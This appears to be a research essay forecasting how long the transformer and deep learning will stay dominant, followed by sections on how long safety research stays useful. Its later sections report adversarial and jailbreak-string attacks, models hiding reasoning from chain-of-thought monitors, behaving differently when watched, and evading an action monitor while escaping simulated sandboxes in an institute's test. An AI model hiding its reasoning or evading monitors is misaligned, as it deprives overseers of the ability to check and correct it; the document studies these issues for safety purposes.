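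*Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami, 2011) uses an economic model of disk drive manufacturers from 1981 to 1998. It separates three reasons why established companies might introduce a new drive size later or earlier than newcomers. A new drive takes sales from the company's old one, which encourages delay. Moving first can keep rivals out, which encourages haste. The established company may also have higher or lower costs than newcomers. All three reasons can apply even when managers judge the market correctly.

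One part of Christensen's account, that challengers first develop in other markets, fits the hardware cases very well. Microprocessors were developed for PCs and workstations before they displaced vector supercomputers and Lisp machines. Graphics processors matured in computer games before they became dominant in supercomputing, and Arm chips matured in phones. All three finished hardware spells in the count ended this way. Another part, that leading products exceed what buyers need, does not fit supercomputers, because their buyers always wanted more speed. Sales volume is a better explanation, because it let the challengers spread design costs over far more chips. King and Baatartogtokh likewise found that growing advantages of scale explained much of the change in at least 40% of their cases.

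Convolutional networks, recurrent translators and the transformer all replaced older AI methods by beating them at tasks they already did, rather than by starting in a new market. Copying a method costs nothing, so a new one doesn't need a separate market to become cheap. A successor to the transformer might find its first users among people who process very long documents or run models on phones, but these past cases give no reason to think it must. It would still need suitable chips.

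### Methods that suit the available chips

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) argues that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if other ideas are better. Its main example is deep learning. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but the field took roughly three decades to accept deep networks as promising.

Hooker mostly blames the hardware. Neural networks spend most of their time multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. An ordinary processor runs instructions largely one after another and fetches its data through a narrow channel to memory, so it spends much of its time waiting for data. A graphics processor does many of the multiplications at once. In 2012 Google trained a network to recognise cats on 16,000 ordinary processor cores. A year later, another team did the same job with two such cores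 and four graphics processors.

An old design can win out over a more efficient new one because it runs better on existing chips. Suppose the new design needs half as many operations, but a chip runs the old design at 60% of its top speed and the new one at 10%. If the old design would take 1 unit of time at top speed, it actually takes 1/0.6 ≈ 1.7 units, while the new one takes 0.5/0.1 = 5. The new design takes three times as long, so most researchers will drop it.

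Hooker's example from the age of specialised chips is the capsule network, an image recognition design meant to fix convolutional networks' trouble with rotated objects. It ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on graphics processors and Google's TPUs. This shows that unusual designs are harder to try, but not that capsule networks would have beaten convolutional networks on chips that suited them. Hooker concedes that nobody can easily establish what would have happened with different hardware.

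Hooker's account of the lost decades also allows for other causes, since she says that an idea usually needs several things to go right at once. The ImageNet competition began only in 2010, and earlier neural networks had far fewer labelled photographs to learn from.

The hardware lottery also fails as a general explanation of long spells of dominance. Engineers designed Lisp machines specifically for symbolic AI, but those machines led for only about four years. Hardware does not easily explain the move from convolutional networks to transformers in image recognition either, since both run well on graphics processors. It explains much better why recurrent networks were replaced in translation, because their word-by-word training made poor use of graphics processors.

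### Custom chips in 2025 and 2026

Once a method wins, chip makers adapt their products to it. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) describes the resulting loop. The transformer ran efficiently on graphics processors, so it attracted more tests, better software and more investment, until its popularity looked like proof of its merit. Chip makers have reason to wait for a winner, because by Hooker's figures a new chip takes two to three years and $30 million to $80 million to develop, and it is profitable only if the work it was built for lasts more than three years. A method therefore has to lead for five or six years from the start of the design to justify a chip, and recurrent translation networks would have been replaced before theirs was ready.

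*Vision-centric generative AI models* (2026), a review of systems that generate images and video, consistently found that chipmakers adapted their chips to a new kind of model only after it was established. Until then, developers ran the model on larger numbers of existing chips. A new method can therefore succeed without its own hardware if it runs well enough on existing chips, as the transformer did in 2017.

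By 2025 Nvidia had substantially adapted its graphics processors for AI. *Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) and Trends* (2025) calls Nvidia's recent models "true transformer/generative AI accelerators", because they have larger units for multiplying matrices and can work with four-bit numbers. Their competitors include Google's TPUs, Intel's Gaudi chips and designs from start-ups such as Tenstorrent, but buyers have been slow to switch. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) estimates that graphics processors still account for about 80% of AI chip revenue, and cites a projection that Nvidia alone will keep 70 to 75% of the market through the decade.

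*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips suited to the transformer could lock the field into it at the expense of rivals such as text diffusion. Diffusion is a weak example, since diffusion models can be transformers. Fast matrix multiplication also helps any other design that consists mostly of matrix multiplication, including convolutional networks, linear attention and Mamba-2. Hybrid models spread in 2025 and 2026 on the same chips. The chips do make it harder to move away from neural networks altogether, or to use networks with unusual operations, such as capsule networks.

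The transformer also depends less on Nvidia's position than it might seem. Google trains transformers on its TPUs and other companies train them mostly on Nvidia's chips, so customers could switch from one to the other without changing the architecture.

Current hardware is poorly suited to the original transformer in one respect. Chips have become faster at arithmetic than at supplying the data for it, which gives developers another reason to replace full attention with methods that use less memory.

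Some newer chips could favor a different model architecture. *The xPU-athalon* (2026), which compares the speed and energy use of eight types of AI hardware, describes chips from Groq that rely on very fast memory and on a compiler that schedules every step in advance. Intel's Itanium also depended on its compiler and failed on ordinary software, but a neural network's steps are much more predictable. Such fast memory takes up a lot of space, so each chip holds little of it. A model that carries a fixed-size state from token to token should therefore suit these chips better than one whose stored record grows with the text. Nobody has yet shown that this advantage is large enough to make a company switch architectures.

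## How long current AI techniques may last

The transformer lacks most of the protections that kept x86 and SQL dominant for decades, so their long runs are a poor guide to its future. In a May 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander made an estimate from age alone, using Lindy's law, which puts a thing's median remaining life at its present age. The transformer is nine years old, so he expected an equally important advance in about nine years, with a 25% chance of one within three. He dated modern deep learning to 2010, which gives a median of sixteen years and a 25% chance within about five.

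To answer the sceptics, Alexander needed only the first three to five years of the forecast, because people who think language models are enough to produce powerful AI expect it in about that time. The same rule also gives ten-year odds, which the 14 past technologies can help to check.

### Where the rule comes from

The Lindy effect is named after Lindy's, a New York delicatessen where comedians speculated about how long one another's careers would last. The Princeton astrophysicist J. Richard Gott reached the same rule independently. He visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old, and reasoned that nothing made the date of his visit special. He therefore had a 50% chance of seeing the Wall in the middle half of its life, in which case it would stand for another 2⅔ to 24 years, or a third to three times its age. It fell 20 years later. Gott (1993) turned this reasoning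 into a general formula in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects*, and the physicist Carlton Caves retells the story in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000).

Suppose a technology has led for *a* years and will lead for *T* years in all. If the present is a random moment in that period, the fraction *a*/*T* is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The technology lasts at least *t* more years if *T* is at least *a* + *t*, which means that the fraction is at most *a*/(*a* + *t*). The chance of this is

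S(t) = a / (a + t)

The transformer has a 9/18, or 50%, chance of lasting nine more years and a 9/12, or 75%, chance of lasting three more. For a technique of any age, the chance of replacement reaches 25% after another third of that age.

In *The Lindy Effect*, Ord (2023) derives the formula from uncertainty about the hazard rate. Suppose the rate *k* is constant but unknown, and every value from 0 to some maximum *K* is equally likely (a flat prior). At rate *k*, the chance of lasting *t* years is e^(−kt). Averaged over all possible rates, this chance is (1 − e^(−Kt)) / (Kt), which is close to 1/(Kt) when *Kt* is large. With this approximation, dividing the chance of lasting *a* + *t* years by the chance of lasting *a* years gives *a*/(*a* + *t*) again, because *K* cancels.

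In this model, a technology's age is evidence about how easy it was to replace all along, and the technology doesn't get harder to replace over time. Suppose replacement rates of 2% and 20% a year looked equally likely at the start. A technology has an 84% chance of lasting nine years at the lower rate and a 17% chance at the higher one, so if it lasts nine years, the lower rate is five times as likely as the higher one.

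The result depends on the maximum hazard rate assumed. If the rate could not exceed 10% a year, *Kt* would not be large after nine years, and the chance that the transformer loses its lead within ten years would be 32% instead of 53%.

The modified Laplace's rule proposed by Sevilla and Erdil also gives *a*/(*a* + *t*) when the event has not yet happened. The rule adds one imaginary event to the record, which here means one displacement in nine years, or an average rate of 11% a year. That is higher than the rate of 9.1% among past AI methods and 4.3% among all 14 technologies. Sevilla and Erdil warn that their rule does badly when the observation period is short and there are good reasons to expect a long wait.

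Other forms of Lindy's law give very different odds. The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot, who named the law, said that the average remaining life equals the present age. Ord shows that this cannot be true of both the average and the median. If it is true of the average, the chance of lasting *t* more years is the square of *a*/(*a* + *t*), and the transformer has a 78% chance of losing its lead within ten years. The writer Nassim Taleb suggested a model in which a thing's strength drifts up and down at random until it hits a minimum. The chance of lasting is then the square root of *a*/(*a* + *t*), and the transformer's chance of losing its lead within ten years is 31%. A technology's lead over its nearest rival could plausibly drift in this way, so there is little reason besides simplicity to prefer 53% to 31%.

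### Odds by age

The next table applies Gott's formula to techniques at several levels of description. Most of the dates are Alexander's. Human feedback means training a model to give the kind of answers people prefer when they compare its responses. Backpropagation, which Alexander does not list, works backwards from a network's output to find how much each weight contributed to the error. Gradient descent in deep networks depends on it, and it became widely known through a 1986 paper.

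The last two columns are based on the past cases. The transformer's figures, for example, come from counting how many of the technologies that led for more than nine years had lost their lead by year 19.

| Technique | Dated from | Age | Loses its lead within ten years, by Lindy's law | All past cases at that age | Past AI methods at that age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible reasoning | 2024 | 2 | 83% | 6 of 12 (50%) | 4 of 5 |
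| Chat models trained on human feedback | 2022 | 4 | 71% | 5 of 11 (45%) | 4 of 5 |
| Transformer | 2017 | 9 | 53% | 3 of 8 (38%) | 2 of 3 |
| Deep learning | 2010 | 16 | 38% | 1 of 5 (20%) | 1 of 1 |
| Backpropagation | 1986 | 40 | 20% | No data | No data |

Lindy's law predicts more turnover than occurred at every age for which there are cases, and the gap is largest for young technologies. But most of the AI methods lost their lead within ten years, whatever their age. There are only six AI methods in the count, and it leaves out the transformer.

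Sevilla and Erdil's formula can also be applied to the past cases. The chance of no displacement in the next *t* years, after *S* displacements in *T* years of observation, is (1 + *t*/*T*)^−(*S*+1). Ten displacements in 230 years give a 37% chance of displacement within ten years, and the six in 66 years among AI methods give 63%. Adding the transformer's eight years of dominance lowers these figures only to 36% and 59%, because one technology's survival for eight or nine years is weak evidence compared with even a short list of past cases.

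The all-cases column may fall with age even if individual technologies don't become harder to replace. Ord gives the example of an unidentified radioactive isotope, which looks more stable the longer it lasts even though its decay rate is constant. The 14 technologies are a similar mixture, in which interfaces such as SQL last for decades and AI methods usually do not. Surviving for nine years would suggest that a technology of unknown kind will last, but the transformer is known to be an AI method, so its age is weaker evidence.

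### The dog bet

Gott's tests of his formula are less impressive than they sound because its ranges are so wide. *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* (Gott, 2007) reports that about 94% of the 313 world leaders in power on the day his 1993 paper appeared left office within the range he gave at 95% confidence. That range puts the remaining time between 1/39 of the present age and 39 times it. For the transformer, it would be 12 weeks to 351 years, so a rule could pass this test and still be badly wrong about the next decade.

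In a sharper test, Caves listed 24 dogs belonging to people in his university department and offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each of the six that were over ten years old. Gott would win if the dog reached twice its age at the time of the bet, and Caves gave him two-to-one odds. Gott declined. All six dogs had died by 2008, according to Caves (2008), a second paper with the same title.

Caves argued that the random-moment reasoning is sound only for a dog whose age is unknown. Once the age is known, the prediction should depend on how long dogs live. He accepted Gott's formula only where nobody can identify a typical time scale. Gott replied that choosing the oldest dogs made them special, and that his formula worked for the group as a whole, but he agreed that records of comparable cases can give better estimates. When Bill Clinton had been president for 127 days, the formula predicted between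 3 and 4,953 more days in office. The terms of earlier presidents narrowed this to between 72 and 4,295 days. Adding the constitutional rules narrowed it to between 226 and 2,796 days, and he served 2,795 more.

Since the two men agree on that point, the past technologies should count for more than the formula, even though there are few of them. A forecaster knows roughly how long such technologies last, just as a dog owner knows roughly how long dogs live.

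Gott also does not apply his formula to marriages at weddings, because guests are there to see the marriage begin, not at a random moment in its life. Similarly, people ask about the future of visible reasoning partly because it is new, so the formula's 83% estimate is probably too high. In 2019, when the transformer was two years old, the formula would have given it a 78% chance of losing its lead by 2026.

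The figures of 38% and 20% in the bottom rows of the table are also hard to reconcile. Deep networks learn by backpropagation, so a technology that replaced deep learning would usually replace backpropagation too. Both figures can be right only if nearly half of deep learning's possible successors also use backpropagation. That could happen, for instance if a hybrid with symbolic rules still contained a trained network, but it seems a lot to assume. The 20% from past cases fits the row below it better.

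### What counts as an equal advance

After the transformer, Alexander lists human feedback and chatbots in 2022 and visible reasoning in 2024. The gaps between his landmarks since 1967 are 43, 7, 5 and 2 years, but they do not show that landmarks are arriving steadily faster. He compiled the list to explain present language models, so it leaves out expert systems and support vector machines, which looked like major advances at the time but are not ancestors of today's models. Recent events also seem more important now than they will later, and a historian writing in 2050 might keep only one of the last two landmarks.

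The starting dates are not consistent either. Alexander dates the transformer from its invention but the last two landmarks from the products that made them famous. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published the modern method of training on human feedback in 2017. Starting from that date lowers the method's chance of losing its lead in the next ten years from 71% to 53%, the same as the transformer's.

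A great advance also does not always replace the old method. The transformer replaced recurrent networks, but human feedback and visible reasoning were added to the transformer, and all three kept deep learning. An advance as important as the transformer could arrive on Alexander's schedule and displace nothing. If half of such advances replaced the leading architecture, the 53% chance of an equal advance within ten years would mean only a 26% chance that the transformer loses its lead. The 26% matters more to someone deciding which architecture to study, while the sceptics Alexander was answering care about the 53% because they want to know when AI will become more capable.

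Inventions also take time to spread. Convolutional networks date from the late 1980s but took over image recognition only in 2013. The transformer became the standard design for translation in about a year but took five to reach the public through ChatGPT. Alexander expects the next wait to be shorter, because most of those five years went to building larger models and companies already have the computers. If the wait were three years, a successor would have to appear by 2033 to lead by 2036, and the chance of an equally large advance arriving in time would drop from 53% to 44% (7/16). But the successor may already exist among today's small-scale rivals, as attention did three years before the transformer.

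### Faster research and stronger leaders

Alexander thinks Lindy's law gives the longest wait one should expect. Easy discoveries run out, but fields usually attract more researchers as they grow, and he argues the two effects tend to cancel out. The number of AI researchers has grown unusually fast, and AI systems are starting to do some of the research.

The effect of automated research on turnover depends on which part of the work it speeds up. Suppose half of the time between major advances is spent finding and programming ideas, and half on the large training runs that test them. If AI does the first half four times as fast and leaves the second unchanged, an advance takes 0.5/4 + 0.5 = 0.625 of the time it used to. Ten years would then bring as much progress as 16 did before, and by Lindy's law the transformer's chance of being matched in that time would rise from 53% to 64%. Even if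 finding and programming ideas took no time at all, the training runs would limit the speedup to a factor of two and the chance to 69%, much as the work that vector units couldn't speed up limited their benefit in supercomputers.

AI programming tools could also speed up replacement, because they can greatly reduce the work of writing the fast software that unusual designs need. But the same tools help engineers improve the transformer. If it improves as quickly as its rivals, it will keep its lead, so faster research need not lead to faster replacement.

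There are also good reasons to expect slower change. A new method has to beat one that thousands of engineers have refined for years. The small neural networks of 1990, for example, failed to beat Gaussian mixtures in speech recognition. Companies also concentrate their money on what already works. Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* reports that OpenAI gave up video generation while focusing on its main language models.

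Alexander argues that the leading companies won't risk a new paradigm while larger language models keep getting better. If progress stopped, he expects a few months of confusion in which they would try out the proposals they already had. This implies that the yearly chance of replacement is low now and would jump when the current approach stalled. That fits poorly with his use of Lindy's law, under which the yearly chance is highest at the start. If he is right about the companies, the 25% chance within three years is too high for a change in the leading technique, and a ten-year forecast depends mostly on whether larger models will keep improving.

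### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

Yann LeCun has repeatedly predicted that current AI architectures will be replaced. In January 2025, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he told the World Economic Forum that a new paradigm for AI architectures would emerge within three to five years, or between 2028 and 2030. His prediction implied a much higher probability than Lindy's law, under which the transformer had a 30 to 40% chance of being matched by another architecture in that time.

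LeCun has since acted on his forecast by leaving Meta after 12 years and raising about $1 billion for a company called AMI, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026). AMI is developing world models, which learn to predict what happens in the physical world. He argues that a small child learns more by watching the world than the largest chatbot learns from all the text online. In January 2026 he told the New York Times that the industry was heading toward a "dead end", according to NYU (2026), where he teaches.

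LeCun repeated the argument in Seoul on October 12, 2026. According to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), a Chinese report of the speech, he said that language models do well at programming and mathematics because those consist of predictable sequences, while most of the real world is much harder to predict. As evidence, he said that a teenager can learn to drive in a few hours of practice, but nobody has built a car that drives itself everywhere.

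Even if LeCun is right about all of this, the transformer could keep its lead in language. World models might open a market in robots and cars, as Arm did in phones, while people kept using language models for text. His forecast also doesn't imply that deep learning will be replaced.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a narrower prediction in early 2026. He bet that there was another architecture to find that would improve on the transformer as much as the transformer had improved on LSTMs, a kind of recurrent network. He suggested that AI models were now good enough to help with the search. He was answering a question about undervalued areas of research, and he gave no date. Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, read too much into this by treating it as a retreat from Altman's earlier claim that OpenAI knew how to build artificial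 general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level ability.

His colleague Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in 2026 that the debate over text models was settled and that these models would "go to AGI". The two statements are compatible, because a method can be good enough to reach a goal and still be replaced by a better one later. Both men have a commercial interest in people being confident about language models, while LeCun has one in people doubting them.

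Fortune (2026) reports that at the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos in January 2026, LeCun called for a completely different approach, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic said AI would replace the work of all software developers within a year. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that current systems were "nowhere near" human-level general intelligence. His comment was about how capable current systems are, and it leaves open whether the next ones will be transformers.

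These forecasts deserve only a small adjustment to the base rate, because nobody has a record of how accurate predictions of the next AI architecture are. Pedro Domingos's suggestion that the deep learning era might end in the 2020s shows how wrong an expert's guess can be.

### Estimates for 2036

The estimates below are judgements that start from the past cases and adjust for the points above. The transformer row counts hybrids as transformers, which lowers the figure because developers could replace most of the attention layers without ending the transformer's lead. The second column of figures takes the example in which AI makes research 1.6 times as fast and assumes that pace lasts the whole decade. Each figure in that column is 1 − (1 − *p*)^1.6, where *p* is the estimate at the past pace.

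| Technique | Loses its lead by 2036, at the past pace of research | At 1.6 times that pace |
|---|---|---|
| Visible reasoning | 60% | 77% |
| Chat models trained on human feedback | 55% | 72% |
| Transformer, including hybrids | 45% | 62% |
| Deep learning | 15% | 23% |
| Backpropagation | 20% | 30% |

The 45% estimate for the transformer lies between the 38% of all past cases at its age that were replaced within ten years and the two in three for AI methods. Any estimate from 30% to 65% would be defensible. The estimate for deep learning is lower than the 20% from past cases because Sood and Tellis's platform technologies, which are about as broad, changed leaders at a rate of only 9 to 17% in ten years, and because most of the transformer's known challengers are also deep networks. The estimate for backpropagation is slightly higher than for deep learning, the reverse of what Lindy's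 law implies, because most successors to deep learning would also end backpropagation's lead, and researchers could find a better way to train deep networks.

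## How long safety research stays useful

If the transformer has about a 45% chance of losing its lead by 2036, part of today's AI safety research could become obsolete. How long a piece of research stays useful depends on which features of the system it relies on. A test of whether a chatbot will help plan a burglary, for example, works on a chatbot of any design.

| The work depends on | Examples | It stops working if |
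|---|---|---|
| A model's internal design | Tools that read attention weights or memory cells | Developers change the design |
| Visible reasoning | Monitors that read a model's working for signs of misconduct | Models reason without writing, or the text stops matching what they do |
| A training method | Learning from human preferences | Developers train models in another way |
| Observable behaviour | Attack tests, isolated test environments, incident records | Behaviour in tests stops resembling behaviour in use |

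### From simulated robots to chatbots

Learning from human preferences has already outlived the networks on which researchers first tried it. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to train programs on goals that people can recognise but cannot easily put into a formula. Their programs played Atari games and controlled simulated robots. From time to time a person watched two clips, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. A second network, the reward predictor, learned to give the clips scores R₁ and R₂ so that

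P(person prefers clip 1) = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

If the scores are 3 and 1, the formula predicts an 88% chance that the person picks the first clip. If people keep picking the second, training lowers the first score and raises the second. Meanwhile, the program practised on its own, trying to earn high scores from the predictor, so people had to judge less than 1% of what it did. About 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, were enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

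In 2022 OpenAI applied the method to language models. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues reported in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion weights, trained this way, to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The method worked on both the small convolutional networks that played Atari and the transformers used for language because it needs only two outputs that a person can compare. Christiano and Leike, who worked on both papers, also helped bring it from one to the other. Its weak point is that people may be unable to compare two long proofs or two large programs, whatever kind of network wrote them.

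### Attacks that outlived their targets

Adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to make a network fail, have been studied for longer. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues described them in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), when convolutional networks were just taking over image recognition. A photograph altered to fool one network often also fooled another with a different design or different training data.

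*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offered a reason why tiny changes to an input can greatly change a network's output. Units in a network add up their inputs, each multiplied by a weight. Suppose a photograph consists of 150,000 numbers between 0 and 1, and the weights have an average size of 0.01. If an attacker changes every number by 0.007 in the direction that raises the total, the total rises by 0.007 × 0.01 × 150,000 = 10.5, but the photograph looks the same. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, moving the total by only about 0.03.

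This argument doesn't depend on convolution, and researchers later fooled vision transformers too. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou, Wang and colleagues searched for strings of odd characters that made openly available chat models answer harmful requests. Some of these strings also worked on commercial chatbots whose weights the researchers had never seen.

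The defences did much worse. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences that a leading conference had accepted that year. Seven relied on making it hard for an attacker to calculate which way to change the input. The researchers got around this, breaking six of the seven completely and the other partly. Image researchers were still using convolutional networks at the time, so a change of architecture did not cause these failures. Safety work can fail early because it was not very good, and a forecast based on the life of the underlying technique misses this risk.

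### Looking inside networks

Interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside a network, has moved between architectures several times. *Techniques for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2018) describes how the work spread from convolutional image networks to recurrent language models. Most individual units in the recurrent models had no obvious meaning, but a few tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. Researchers then turned to transformers.

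Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, tested a move in the other direction. They applied three methods developed for transformers to Mamba and RWKV, two recurrent designs without ordinary attention:

- Steering adds a fixed list of numbers to a network's internal state to push it towards a behaviour. Researchers obtain the list by averaging the state over answers that show the behaviour and subtracting the average over answers that do not.
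- The tuned lens converts the state after each layer into a guess at the next word, so that a researcher can watch the prediction form.
- Probes are small classifiers that look for the right answer inside a model. Here the model had extra training to answer wrongly whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the question.

All three methods worked to some degree. Steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 15 percentage points in a Mamba model with 2.8 billion weights and at most 20 in a comparable transformer. It had little or no effect on flattery or refusal in either. The tuned lens's predictions improved with each layer, as they do in transformers. Probes trained only on easy questions without "Bob" still ranked a right answer above a wrong one more than 70% of the time on hard questions with "Bob", compared with 50% for guessing.

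Recurrent networks also allowed a new form of steering, through the compact state they carry from word to word. Combining it with the existing form worked slightly better than using either alone.

The tuned lens transferred because it requires only that each layer add its result to a running total. Mamba and RWKV both do this, as did the ResNet image classifiers in which researchers found readable early predictions in 2016. That experiment partly inspired the lens. A small design change can therefore disrupt such a tool more than a new architecture does. The lens worked on Mamba, which is not a transformer, but it would probably need reworking for Kimi K3, a transformer that uses attention scores in place of the running total.

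Safety tools built for transformers carry over only partly to hybrid models, which combine attention with other kinds of layers. Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, switched off the attention layers in the hybrids RecurrentGemma and Jamba. The models could then no longer find a fact placed earlier in the text, and the other layers did not compensate. Researchers studying how such a model retrieves facts can therefore start with the attention tools built for transformers. But most of Kimi K3's layers have no attention weights of the original kind, and the tools reveal little about what those layers contribute.

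### A subject that disappeared

Some interpretability work did lose its subject. Until 2018 the leading language models were recurrent, and many were LSTMs, which store information in memory cells. *Input Switched Affine Networks* (2016) introduced a recurrent network whose designers wanted it to be easy to interpret. Each letter has its own matrix W and its own list of numbers v, and on reading a letter the network calculates

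new state = W × old state + v

If the state starts at zero and the network reads "h" and then "i", the state becomes W_i × v_h + v_i. The first term comes from "h", adjusted for the "i" that followed, and the second comes from "i" alone. This lets a researcher divide any prediction exactly among the letters that produced it. Murdoch and Szlam did something similar for LSTMs in 2017 by tracking how their memory cells changed from step to step.

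Both methods explained networks that have memory cells and pass a state from word to word. The transformer has neither, and within about two years hardly anyone was still choosing the earlier kind of network for new language models. Researchers could reuse the general idea of dividing a prediction among its inputs, but not the calculations.

The calculations may become useful again. For a given input, a Mamba layer also multiplies its old state by one term and adds another, as does the linear attention in Kimi K3. But only the form of the arithmetic is similar, and Mamba models and Kimi K3 both have many such layers with other processing between them.

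Successful transfers are easier to find than failures, because later researchers cite the methods they still use. The cases above therefore probably make safety work look more durable than it is.

### Visible reasoning

The evidence about visible reasoning has changed faster than the other evidence. A monitor, usually another language model, reads a model's written reasoning and flags signs of misconduct. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere, argues that this can work because models must write out their reasoning on hard problems and tend to do so even when they don't need to.

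The second reason comes from the design of the transformer. Information passes up through the layers and returns to the lower ones only when the model writes a token and then reads it. Suppose a network has 80 layers and a problem takes 200 steps, each of which needs the result of the one before. If each layer can do one step, the network needs at least three passes, and the tokens written between them carry the intermediate results. A monitor can read those tokens as long as they are in ordinary language.

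Korbak and colleagues warned that this advantage was fragile, for four reasons:

- Heavy use of reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers however the model reached them, could let the text drift away from readable English.
- Developers might reward reasoning for being short or inoffensive, so that it reflects the model's real working less closely.
- Training that only makes the final answers look good could have the same effect, since the same weights produce both.
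- A new architecture might do long reasoning internally.

For some months, the evidence on monitoring models' reasoning was encouraging. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, from December 2025, reported that monitoring a model's reasoning could be far more effective than monitoring its actions and outputs alone. In March 2026, OpenAI still found that models' reasoning was generally easy to monitor and that models struggled to control what it revealed.

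In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, quote the company's documentation, which reports "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability". Google DeepMind called its Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging" to monitor than earlier models, though it still found the reasoning legible. Anthropic raised similar concerns about its most powerful models.

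Journalists reported that Astra uses a "looped transformer", but OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. A looped network runs the same layers several times before writing a token. Three loops through 80 layers allow 240 steps, enough to solve the 200-step problem without writing anything. Such a model would still be a transformer by most definitions. Hybrids change the architecture more visibly, but they never send information from a later layer back to an earlier one, so they may harm monitoring less than looping does.

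The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's testing body, published measurements in December, and 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the main figures. Without writing any working, Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when AISI told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use.

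In one test, a monitor watched only models' actions, not their reasoning, as they tried to break out of simulated sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what a program can reach. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused the task in 64% of runs, so silent escapes made up about 16% of all runs. The Institute used a pre-release version without the usual safeguards. The monitor caught nearly all escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

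This result matters for the fourth kind of safety work, which depends only on observable behaviour. Monitoring a model's actions doesn't require the model to be a transformer, so a monitor should still work after a change of architecture. It may not work if the models become much more skilled. The Institute also found that models sometimes behave differently when someone is monitoring them, which makes behavioural tests in general less reliable.

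OpenAI researchers similarly expect models' reasoning text to become harder to monitor as models become more capable. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) studied two indirect measures of monitorability, both of which they call imperfect: how well a model reasons without writing, and how well it can control what it writes. Models reasoned better without writing as they got better at predicting text in pretraining, the first stage of training, and also with some changes of architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could improve their control over what they write.

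In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, the blogger draganover (2026) collected further evidence for the link between better pretraining and reduced monitorability. If the link holds, the ordinary progress that every company is seeking will make monitoring harder, even without a new paradigm.

However, there is some evidence that further training can make a model's reasoning easier to monitor. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards a model when its reasoning carries information about its answer. This stage uses no monitor, so the model gets no practice at deceiving one. Monitoring improved in all three models they tested. The reasoning of these models had become harder to monitor, in one case because training had shortened it and in another because the model had been trained against a monitor.

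This could get models to write their reasoning down again, but they still would not need to. A model that can do 40 minutes' worth of mathematics internally may write informative text most of the time and leave it out when it matters. The three test models had also lost their readability through deliberate damage, not through the pretraining gains that Wang and colleagues worry about.

Monitoring a model's visible reasoning can fail even while such reasoning is still in universal use. Davies and Bearman say monitoring works only if five conditions all hold. The reasoning has to exist and be necessary, people have to be able to read it, it has to match what the model computes, the monitor has to detect the harm, and the monitor has to catch more than one that looks at actions alone. The 60% chance that visible reasoning loses its lead by 2036 covers only part of the first condition.

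Experts also did not foresee how quickly oversight would weaken. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to map how this might happen. Seven months later, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties oversight depends on were weakening, some faster than UK AISI had anticipated. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) still treats monitors as a core approach, because developers cannot guarantee that their models will behave as intended.

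### Laws that count computation

Rules can also depend on a technique. Under several laws, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model determines whether it needs extra scrutiny. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful models, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ and includes later fine-tuning in the count.

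These rules count operations regardless of architecture, so they treat a hybrid like a transformer. But they rely on the link between computation and ability. Suppose better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third every year. A model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need 10²⁵ after about two years (3^2.1 ≈ 10), and equally capable models would then start to fall below the European threshold of 10²⁵. The largest new models would still be above it, because companies keep spending more.

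Training computation is also a worse guide to a model's ability when much of that ability comes from reasoning for longer after release. Looped networks cause a similar problem because each use can take more or less computation than the size of the training run would suggest.

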